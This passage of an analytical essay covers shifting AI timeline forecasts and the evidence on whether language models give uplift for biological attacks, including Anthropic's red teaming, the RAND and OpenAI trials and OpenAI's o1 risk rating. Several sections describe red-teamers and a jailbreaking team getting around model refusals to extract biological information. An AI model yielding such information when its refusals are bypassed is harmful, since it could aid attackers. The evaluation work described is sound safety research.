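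Another possible explanation is that the researchers changed their minds mostly about generality. In 2022, someone could have expected separate programs to write essays, translate text and produce code within a few years while thinking a single system able to do everything was far away. After using ChatGPT, the same person might have kept the dates for the separate tasks but expected HLMI sooner. The survey can't confirm this because AI Impacts did not ask people why their views had changed.

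By October 2023 the researchers expected most of the tasks fairly soon. They gave at least a 50% chance within ten years to all but six of the 39, and some had 50% dates no later than 2028, including the payment website and fine-tuning a language model without human help. The preprint gives these waits for the other six:

| Task | Years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
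| Replicate a machine-learning study | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Conduct a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 |

The last of these implies 2050, three years after the date for machines doing every task better than people. Different subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual contradicted themselves, but the dates are not very consistent. I trust the direction of change in this survey more than any particular date in it.

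### The closest questions to biology and cyber operations

Only one of the 39 tasks resembles a dangerous capability in either field. It required AI to find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, with no human help beyond a one-sentence description of the task. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, or by about 2033, the latest date for any task they expected in that period.

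Finding a flaw is also the first step in attacking it, so the answer is some evidence about offence. But an attacker must then write a working exploit and use it without getting caught, whereas the task was to repair the flaw. AI Impacts introduced the question in 2023, so there is no 2022 estimate to compare it with. None of the tasks involved biology.

AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was 86% for false information, including deepfakes, and 79% for manipulation of public opinion.

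This is useful evidence that concern about misuse was common among ordinary AI researchers by late 2023, but it can't be turned into a forecast. A respondent might have considered an engineered virus likely, or unlikely but terrible enough to deserve concern, and Grace and colleagues say their results cannot separate the two. The question also covered the next thirty years as a whole, so the answers don't show when respondents expected the danger.

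The surveyed researchers did not become notably more pessimistic about the outcome between 2022 and 2023, even though their timelines shortened by 13 years. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, stayed at 5%, and the mean barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the new 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

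| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The wait for HLMI fell from 24 years to 18. This revision was smaller than the one in 2023, but it makes the earlier one harder to dismiss as a brief overreaction to ChatGPT. If the researchers had just got carried away, I would have expected the date to move later again once the novelty wore off. The forecasts for the two definitions were still 56 years apart.

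This time the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment also rose, from 5% to 10%. The mean rose less, to 18.3%.

The comparison with 2023 is a little weaker than the earlier one. AI Impacts again invited authors from the six venues, but the response rate fell to 10%. Of the 2,052 people who responded, 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies have been publishing less at those venues. If those staff expect general AI sooner than academics do, the whole field's estimate would be earlier than 2042.

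The delay also limited the survey's usefulness. In October 2025, its lead author Katja Grace was still promising the 2024 results soon in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. Readers in 2025 therefore had to rely on the series' two-year-old estimate of 2047. When the new estimate appeared, the answers behind it were 21 months old.

### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasts for general AI were already much earlier than the researchers' before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022, the Metaculus forecast for the stronger form was 2040, two decades earlier than the survey's date for HLMI that summer, although the Metaculus criteria differ from HLMI. By December 2024, the researchers' date was 2042, close to the Metaculus forecast from more than two years earlier.

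Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. If these refer to the stronger form, as the dates suggest, the forecast hardly changed between October 2022 and 2023, then moved eight years earlier by 2025. ChatGPT may have surprised Metaculus users less than it surprised the wider research community, because they had been following language models closely enough to expect something like it.

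On 26 July 2026 the Metaculus median forecasts were August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The median for the weak form had also been in 2028 in October 2022, so the forecast wait shrank from about six years to two only because time had passed.

Other forecasters who relied on judgement gave similar dates. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a median of 2043 in 2023. Most formal models gave later dates, ranging from 2052 for a model based on biological anchors to beyond 3000 for one based on the rate of new insights. Grace and colleagues suggest that people using judgement may have paid more attention to recent progress in machine learning. That would also make their forecasts change more quickly after an impressive release.

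### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, had thought human-level AI was between "a few decades and a century" away. In 2023 he shortened his estimate to between a few years and two decades.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or longer to become smarter than people, but no longer did. A few days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

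Both men had shortened their estimates more than the surveyed researchers had. The latest date in either of their new ranges was 2043, 20 years from 2023, which was earlier than the survey's 50% date of 2047. But neither gave a probability for his range, and it's unclear whether 20 years was a firm upper limit or just the end of what seemed most plausible.

Their revisions are worth taking seriously because both are experts and both were moving away from views they had held for years. But two famous people changing their minds is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because researchers whose estimates hadn't changed had nothing new to announce. Grace and colleagues also thank Bengio for taking part in their 2023 survey, so the two kinds of evidence overlap a little.

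## The first dated warnings about biology, in 2023

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that human-level AI might be only years away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified at the same hearing. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) forecast a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems could supply the specialist knowledge that most people lack and would need to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Others warned about AI and biology that year without giving a date.

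### Amodei's testimony

The forecast came out of a six-month study of whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the forecast, reports that the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful information out of its model. The experts used a version without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public models, and they learned to get around its refusals, so they were testing what the model knew rather than what it would tell an ordinary user.

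In most of the areas tested, the model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers only occasionally, but in some areas it did so frequently. Larger models seemed to do better. Amodei told the senators that some steps in misusing biology require knowledge that Google and textbooks lack, and that current systems could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably".

Unreliability matters a lot when a task has many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a model's advice is right 80% of the time on each. If the errors are independent and the user never notices one, all ten pieces of advice are right only 11% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. A model could therefore look harmless for years and then become useful quite quickly, which is one reason to warn early. Real users catch some mistakes, and experts catch more than novices do.

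Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help an attacker do more than internet access alone would allow. It described this effect as probably small in 2023 but growing fairly fast. Anthropic had planned but not yet run a comparison between language models and search engines, so its claim rested mainly on the experts' judgement of the model's answers.

Two to three years from the hearing means July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic's post gives the same range and adds "rather than five or more", but neither document gives a probability. A "substantial risk" could mean 10% to one senator and 60% to another. The phrase had no agreed range of probabilities, unlike the terms on the UK's probability yardstick.

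The forecast also applied only if developers failed to put appropriate guardrails in place, which makes it less clear what Amodei was predicting. He seems to have meant how much help a malicious user could get, because he went on to describe how Anthropic had trained its models to refuse requests for such help and built systems to detect misuse. If he meant what models would know, the condition would hardly matter, because guardrails mainly affect what a model tells people. On the more likely reading, good guardrails could prevent the outcome, so an uneventful 2026 would not show that he had been wrong about the technology. But one company's guardrails would not be enough, because, as he pointed out, someone might build their own system, steal one or adapt an open-source model.

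The condition soon dropped out of the discussion. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Amodei leaves it out of his spoken statement. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had read the written testimony, but his opening remarks were even less careful. He said several witnesses put the timeline at two years, possibly less, before "we see" some of the most severe biological dangers. The warning had changed from a risk that AI would be able to help with an attack in two to three years to an expectation of seeing the danger in two. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) describes concern in both parties.

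Amodei used the forecast to argue for compulsory testing of new models before release, and he accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. A slowdown would have hurt Anthropic too, although a company that already ran such tests might have found the rules easier to meet than its competitors.

### The extrapolation behind the date

Amodei called his forecast a "straightforward extrapolation". He said that the power of an AI system could be measured roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each but no total. Multiplying his rates together gives these figures:

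| | Slowest rates | Fastest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2x | 5x |
| Speed of each chip, per year | 1.4x (doubling every two years) | 2x |
| Effectiveness of algorithms, per year | 2x | 2x |
| All three together, after one year | about 6x | 20x |
| After two years | 32x | 400x |
| After three years | about 180x | 8,000x |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the number of chips. After three years, a developer would need 125 times as many chips as at the start under the fastest rate, and eight times as many under the slowest.

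These growth rates don't give a date unless we also know how much more of the combined input a model would need before it could fill in the missing steps, and Amodei didn't say. If it needed 100 times as much, models would get there in about 1.5 years at the fastest rates and 2.7 years at the slowest, which roughly fits his forecast. If it needed 100,000 times as much, they would take between 3.8 and 6.6 years.

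Anthropic may have had a better basis for the date than it published. It had built quantitative tests and seen signs that larger models did better, so perhaps it could extrapolate from their scores. Anthropic called the details of its findings highly sensitive and shared them privately with officials. That was a reasonable precaution, but everyone else had to take the date largely on trust.

Even a good curve might have wrongly predicted when models would reach the threshold. They could reach it later than predicted, because a model can improve at most biology questions and still fail at a step that its training data barely covers, and extra computing power does not supply the missing data. They could also reach it earlier, since Anthropic expected tools to make models more capable in biology, and a developer can add tools without using more chips.

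The UK government drew a similar distinction in its assessment of generative AI that October. It thought developers would almost certainly release larger and better language models by 2025, but found it unclear how far this would lead to significantly better practical applications. Amodei's figures were good evidence that models would be much stronger by 2026, but much weaker evidence of when a model would pass a particular threshold in biology.

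### Other warnings in 2023

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a non-profit research organisation, had raised the subject with another Senate committee on 8 March. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the threats for which the United States was unprepared. He recommended more spending on biodefence because AI might help people design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones. He did not say when this might happen and cited no study to support it.

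Amodei mentioned Matheny's testimony as raising similar concerns, but Matheny emphasised the risk that AI would make the worst weapons more dangerous, while Amodei emphasised the risk that it would let many more people make such weapons.

These dangers also tend to involve different software. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes language models, which can explain a subject to non-experts, from biological design tools. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these tools as programs that predict, simulate and engineer biological molecules.

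When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a system card, the company's account of the model's risks and how it tested for them. Outside experts researched a set of questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy.

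OpenAI thought this would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and others were wrong, especially the longer ones. The wrong answers often looked persuasive, which is a bigger problem for a novice than for an expert. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to obtain such a weapon.

Because the experts compared GPT-4 with search engines, this test came closer to measuring uplift than the published part of Anthropic's study did. But it measured how long research took, and saving a few hours of reading may make little difference to a project that takes months in a laboratory. OpenAI also combined its results for all four kinds of weapon, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 helped with biology.

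In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT on whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Three groups of three to four non-scientist students and instructors each spent an hour questioning a range of chatbots, including GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. The paper summarises what the groups reported afterwards.

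Soice and colleagues considered the results worrying enough to publish, but called the exercise qualitative. They had not pre-registered it or kept detailed records. No group worked without chatbots, so the exercise didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what the students could have found by searching. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and probably knew better than most people what to ask. Nobody did any laboratory work, and Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

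Some of the more careful testing that year was private. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told senators in December that his biosecurity firm had been working with developers of leading language models since February. Its work included controlled experiments and attempts to draw out dangerous answers.

### The sceptics' reply

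One objection to the warnings was that the information was already public. OpenAI described GPT-4's main contribution as collecting public but hard-to-find information and making it understandable. If a determined person could have gathered the same material in a few more hours, GPT-4 had only saved them time. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* leaves open whether the language models of 2023 taught such subjects any better than search engines did.

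This objection doesn't fully apply to Amodei's claim, which was about knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. But it does raise the question of how a model that had learned mostly from text could have acquired that knowledge. Perhaps the pieces were scattered across many specialist papers and the model could put them together.

Public information is also of little use to someone who doesn't know to look for it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis is that its chief scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working with. Textbooks could presumably have corrected him, but a language model might have pointed out the mistake without his asking, which a search engine would not do.

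A second objection was that the hardest parts depend on tacit knowledge, which instructions alone can't supply. If so, Anthropic's experts could have judged every answer correctly and still overestimated the danger, because someone with correct answers could still fail in the lab. An attacker would also need materials and equipment, which OpenAI noted are often hard to get because of export controls and licences.

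The strength of this objection depends on how much tacit knowledge people can put into words. A novice whose experiment has failed may need only to know which of several things went wrong, and a model might be able to identify it. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested its models on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Anthropic later found some uplift for novices in a small study, though even the best plan written with a model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

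In 2023 neither side could cite a published trial comparing novices' attempts at the laboratory work with and without a chatbot. The sceptics had good reason to doubt Amodei's date, but they had not shown that the danger was ten or twenty years away.

### How governments responded

The British government published its assessment of generative AI on 26 October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, listed the use of AI to design bioweapons among the misuses the summit would focus on.

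The UK government judged that violent groups could use generative AI to assemble knowledge for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. It warned that AI might lower the remaining barriers faster, such as the need for tacit knowledge and access to equipment. But it judged that dependence on physical supply chains would almost certainly (a probability of about 95% or more) still hinder sophisticated physical attacks up to 2025. It expected digital threats such as cyber-attacks to be more likely and more damaging over that period.

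This sounds less alarming than Amodei's testimony, but the two barely conflict. The assessment looked ahead only to 2025, while Amodei's estimate of two to three years meant between July 2025 and July 2026. The government also saw a realistic possibility that generative AI would accelerate some related technologies, including biotechnology, by 2025, and thought any resulting increase in risk would probably come later. Its assessment could therefore have been right even if the danger Amodei described arrived in 2026.

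President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI four days after the British assessment came out. The order required companies to tell the government about their safety tests and security measures for "dual-use foundation models". The definition, as quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), covers models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use biological and similar weapons. Since officials can't easily test for that, the order used computing power as a temporary substitute until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions.

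Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* quotes the clause that required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A separate limit made sense because biological design tools are much smaller than the leading chatbots, and a single limit of 10^26 would have missed all of them. But at least one model had already passed the lower limit when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap used about 6 × 10^23 operations to train a protein model between January and June 2023. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the limit. Developers had been increasing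 the computing power used to train such models by eight to ten times a year. At that rate, the successor to a model at a tenth of the limit could pass it in about a year.

The word "primarily" also left a gap. According to Epoch AI, a general model trained with 10^25 operations could include all roughly seven billion known protein sequences in its training data without reaching either limit, because most of that data would still be text.

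The limits had the same weakness as Amodei's extrapolation, since they measured what went into a model, and nobody had shown that biological models became dangerous at 10^23 operations. But they were easier to defend as a rule than as a forecast, because developers can estimate computing power before training begins. Developers who passed the limit also only had to report it, so setting it too low would have done little damage.

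Other parts of the order did not depend on computing power. Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons, and told the Secretary of Defense to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies (Federal Register, 2023). He also ordered a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which could make an attack harder regardless of when AI reached the threshold. Agencies that funded life-science research would require the scientists they supported to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

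President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). The reporting limit for biological models therefore lost its legal basis about six months before the period in Amodei's forecast began.

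## Biology in 2024: trials with little effect, then stronger models

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who used a language model and the internet with people who used only the internet. The argument over Amodei's forecast had lacked this kind of comparison. Experts scored what the participants wrote, and neither study found a statistically significant difference between the groups. Some readers took this to mean that chatbots were no help. By the end of the year OpenAI had raised its rating of the biological risk from its models, and Anthropic was urging governments to act within eighteen months.

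### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups. Each team received one of four scenarios, which involved groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each person could work at most 80 hours. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023.

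Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, which penalises a plan that scores well on one and badly on the other. Scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, for example, while 3 and 3 give 3.

| Teams | Average viability score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
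|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Model A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Model B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that.

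With only 12 teams, though, the estimate is very imprecise. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models could have made plans noticeably worse or noticeably better. Mouton and colleagues say their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but the study would have missed a true one-point improvement about half the time, because the estimate would fall below one point as often as above it.

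Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added a team skilled at jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering questions it is supposed to refuse), and it got the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team also succeeded mainly by carefully reading scientific papers. Two other added teams had a model and operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last. No similar team worked without a model, so the study can't show whether a model helps novices, the main question Amodei's testimony raised.

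Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google, so the result partly measures the safeguards. Model B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team using Model B said it had got the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the original 12, which suggests that people's impressions of how much a chatbot has helped them are a poor substitute for a comparison group.

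Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of 2023. They had better evidence for this than the p-value alone, since no team produced a satisfactory plan and the chat logs contained nothing important that wasn't on the internet. They also cited the rarity of such attacks. One terrorism database lists 209,706 attacks over 50 years, of which 36 involved biological weapons. But they did not measure how far beyond the models the task was, and they said it could be "just beyond". In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

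### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, describes a trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked alone on five research tasks covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from choosing an idea to releasing an agent. Graders from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

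On a scale of 1 to 10, experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students, though this may be partly because language models write longer answers. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster, whereas the experts who tried it before its release in 2023 had sometimes saved hours.

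The experts gained more than the students, but the trial can't show whether this was because of their knowledge or because their version of GPT-4 lacked safeguards. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. Participants worked in sessions of up to five hours and GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a patient attacker with better tools might have gained more. But the participants only had to write answers, not carry out the work. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Because bioterrorism is rare despite this, it thought attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise than by a lack of information.

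### Why a non-significant result is not a zero

OpenAI compared the groups on several measures, for each task and for both experts and students. If there is no real effect, 20 comparisons at the usual 0.05 level will produce one false positive on average. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise give up to 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 0.001.

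None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done this. The correction protects against searching through many unplanned comparisons until one looks interesting, but here the obvious question from the start was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. If each task were a coin flip, that would happen by luck one time in 32.

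Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural measure to test, but the coin-flip calculation overstates the evidence. The same people did all five tasks, so a GPT-4 group that happened to include slightly better biologists could have scored higher on all five. Choosing the main test after seeing the results is also risky, even when the choice is sensible. The larger trial he proposed, with a single test announced in advance, would have addressed both problems.

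The more basic difficulty is that the trial was small, with 25 people in each group. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Chance could explain this fourfold difference. If the same five experts would have reached that score with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

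If GPT-4 really did raise the success rate from 4% to 16%, that would be a large effect by most standards. But a trial with 25 people in each group would still miss it about two thirds to four fifths of the time, depending on the test used to judge statistical significance. OpenAI's data are therefore weak evidence both for and against a fourfold increase.

Some readers still reported that the study had found no effect. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, although its text said the study was too small to detect small effects. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their results, since RAND's study tested planning and OpenAI's tested access to information. He also noted that OpenAI's scoring could hide differences between participants. Those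 who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew most of the process could score about the same as someone who knew none of it.

Scientists normally design their tests to avoid false positives, but OpenAI pointed out that a developer looking for early signs of danger should worry more about false negatives. A trial that wrongly suggests some uplift leads to more testing, while one that wrongly suggests none may lead the developer to release something dangerous. OpenAI also didn't know how large an increase would matter, so it couldn't have judged whether 0.88 was alarming even if the estimate had been precise.

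### The argument from marginal risk

The trials mattered especially to the debate over open models, which anyone can download and modify. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers argued that this debate should be about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. They found that published research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for bioweapons or cyberattacks.

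The argument is that restricting a model prevents an attack only if the attacker would have done worse without it. If a search engine provides the same help, the restriction stops nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool. So anyone proposing restrictions needs to compare the chatbot with the alternatives, not just list alarming things it has said. OpenAI accepted this principle when it designed its trial, and RAND's study followed it too.

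This seems right about what to measure, but it is less clear what to do when the measurements are poor. In early 2024, supporters of open models could correctly say that nobody had shown any significant added risk, and their opponents could correctly reply that nobody had run a trial large enough to rule it out. The underlying disagreement was about which side should have to prove its case.

The other reply was that the evidence concerned only existing models. Marcus argued that even if GPT-4 could not help a malicious expert succeed, that would not show whether GPT-5 could. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged much the same limit in their own study. Even a sceptical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which described the worst-case scenarios as unlikely, limited its claim to AI "in its current configurations".

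A defender of open models could argue for assessing each new model separately, so that a release in 2024 needn't depend on guesses about 2026. That works for an online service, which the company can change or withdraw, but less well for a downloaded model, because users can remove its safeguards, train it further on specialist material and connect it to new tools. RAND had tested neither specially trained models nor models without guardrails. The marginal-risk argument didn't include an estimate of when models would become dangerous. It supported waiting for evidence, some of which had appeared by September.

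### OpenAI raises its rating

That month OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of a series of models trained to work through a chain of reasoning before answering (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI rated the series Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* points out that the company had rated GPT-4o Low about a month earlier.

A medium rating meant that the model could give experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI rated the risk no higher because such experts already knew a great deal and non-experts could not use the models to create a threat.

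OpenAI kept the rating when it updated the *OpenAI o1 System Card* in December. OpenAI (2024) gives several comparisons between the full o1 model and people with laboratory experience:

| Test | o1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty laboratory procedures, written answers | Below both expert figures | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
| BioLP-Bench, a similar published test | 33–34% | Average 38.4% |
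| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | Between the two expert figures | Median 57%, consensus 80% |

o1 scored 59% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, 18 percentage points above GPT-4o. OpenAI also asked 46 biologists to compare answers to long questions about biological threats. The biologists judged answers from o1 without safeguards to be more accurate than good answers by human experts 75% of the time, and easier to carry out in a laboratory 80% of the time.

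These results are good evidence that o1 had more useful knowledge of biology than its predecessors, but much weaker evidence about uplift. Six experts used o1 for a week and all found that it helped them beyond what the internet offered, but OpenAI describes no control group, and RAND's study had shown that such impressions can be unreliable. OpenAI did not report repeating its January trial with o1, so we can't say that uplift rose above 0.88 points, only that scores improved on tests that might be related to uplift.

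OpenAI's reason for rating o1 Medium rather than High is also questionable. OpenAI said that o1 could not enable non-experts because creating a biological threat requires hands-on skills that the models cannot replace. This is plausible, but it isn't the result of a test on non-experts. The same argument would apply to any model that only produces text, however much it knew, so it can't be used to decide when such a model should move from Medium to High. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* similarly objects that showing o1-preview helps trained experts does not establish whether it also helps novices.

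Some researchers had begun to study laboratory work directly. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that Los Alamos National Laboratory had been assessing since July how GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks such as growing cells. A controlled trial of novices in a laboratory came later.

The rating changed OpenAI's view of what its newest model could do. The company said that help for experts might be a leading indicator of future developments, but it did not say when it expected a model to be rated High.

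### "Substantially closer"

At the end of October, in *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic recalled its 2023 warning that the most advanced AI systems "might pose real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains within 2-3 years". It then revised that estimate, writing, "we believe we are now substantially closer to such risks."

Anthropic could have said this without shortening its forecast, because the period in Amodei's testimony, July 2025 to July 2026, was substantially closer by the end of October 2024, at nine to 21 months away. The company did not say that it now expected the risks before July 2025, or that they were more likely early in the period than late, either of which would have meant a shorter forecast. It added that it did not know exactly when the real dangers would arrive.

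Anthropic came closest to giving a new date when it advised governments to act within eighteen months. That deadline, April 2026, falls within the original period.

The dated forecast in Amodei's written testimony concerned biology, while Anthropic's 2024 statement applied the two to three years to cyber as well. Anthropic said that its models could already help with a broad range of offensive cyber tasks and that it expected the next generation to be more effective. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, it said that uplift over existing software and internet tools was "still relatively small" but growing rapidly.

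The main public evidence of models' scientific ability came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best score on its hardest section rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% for o1 in September 2024, close to human experts' 81.2%. Anthropic also quoted the UK AI Safety Institute's finding that several models answered science questions about as well as people with doctorates.

As with the 2023 extrapolation, though, it was unclear how to get a date from the scores, because nobody had published a way to convert a GPQA score into a novice's chance of succeeding in a laboratory. Anthropic said its own testers had also seen continued progress, but it gave no figures for uplift, so outsiders couldn't check how small it was or how fast it was growing.

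### Amodei's dates and the International AI Safety Report

Amodei gave more specific dates in interviews. In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that ASL-3 could easily come that year or the next, and that ASL-4 could come anywhere between 2025 and 2028. He associated ASL-4 with models that would greatly increase what states could do, which is harder than helping an individual with little expertise. In November he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he would not be surprised if Anthropic reached ASL-3 in 2025, and that reaching it in 2024 was still possible.

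The ASL-3 dates barely moved. Anthropic had written in September 2023 that its ASL-3 rules might become relevant within a year or two, meaning between September 2024 and September 2025. By November 2024, most of 2024 had passed without that happening, and Amodei was focusing on 2025. Anthropic had also rewritten the ASL-3 threshold in October, so his two statements were not about exactly the same event. His ASL-4 range did add a date for a more dangerous level, but it spanned four years, which makes it hard to get wrong, and he gave no probability.

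Because Anthropic could apply its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, these dates fit comfortably with its statement that uplift was still small.

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, showed the clearest change in confidence. The interim edition of May 2024 found no strong evidence that existing systems made it easier to obtain biological weapons than the internet did, and stressed how few studies there were. The first full edition, of January 2025, reported that new models could write better technical instructions for making pathogens and toxins than people with doctorates did, but that it was still uncertain how useful this would be to novices.

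Neither edition gave a year when AI would become dangerous in biology. The experts had become more confident that current models could contribute something, partly because of OpenAI's tests of o1. Their second edition therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of OpenAI's rating, though it shows that the rating persuaded people outside the company to take the risk more seriously.

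## What biology experts expected at the end of 2024, and what tests then showed

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 gave no year for when AI would become dangerous in biology, but the Forecasting Research Institute was asking for dates that winter. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), published in July, reported the answers of 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. Most of the specialists expected the capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

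By April 2025 an OpenAI model had already reached one of them, a score on a virology test. Yet that summer, novices with access to chatbots completed a sequence of tasks in a real laboratory no more often than novices with only the internet.

### The survey

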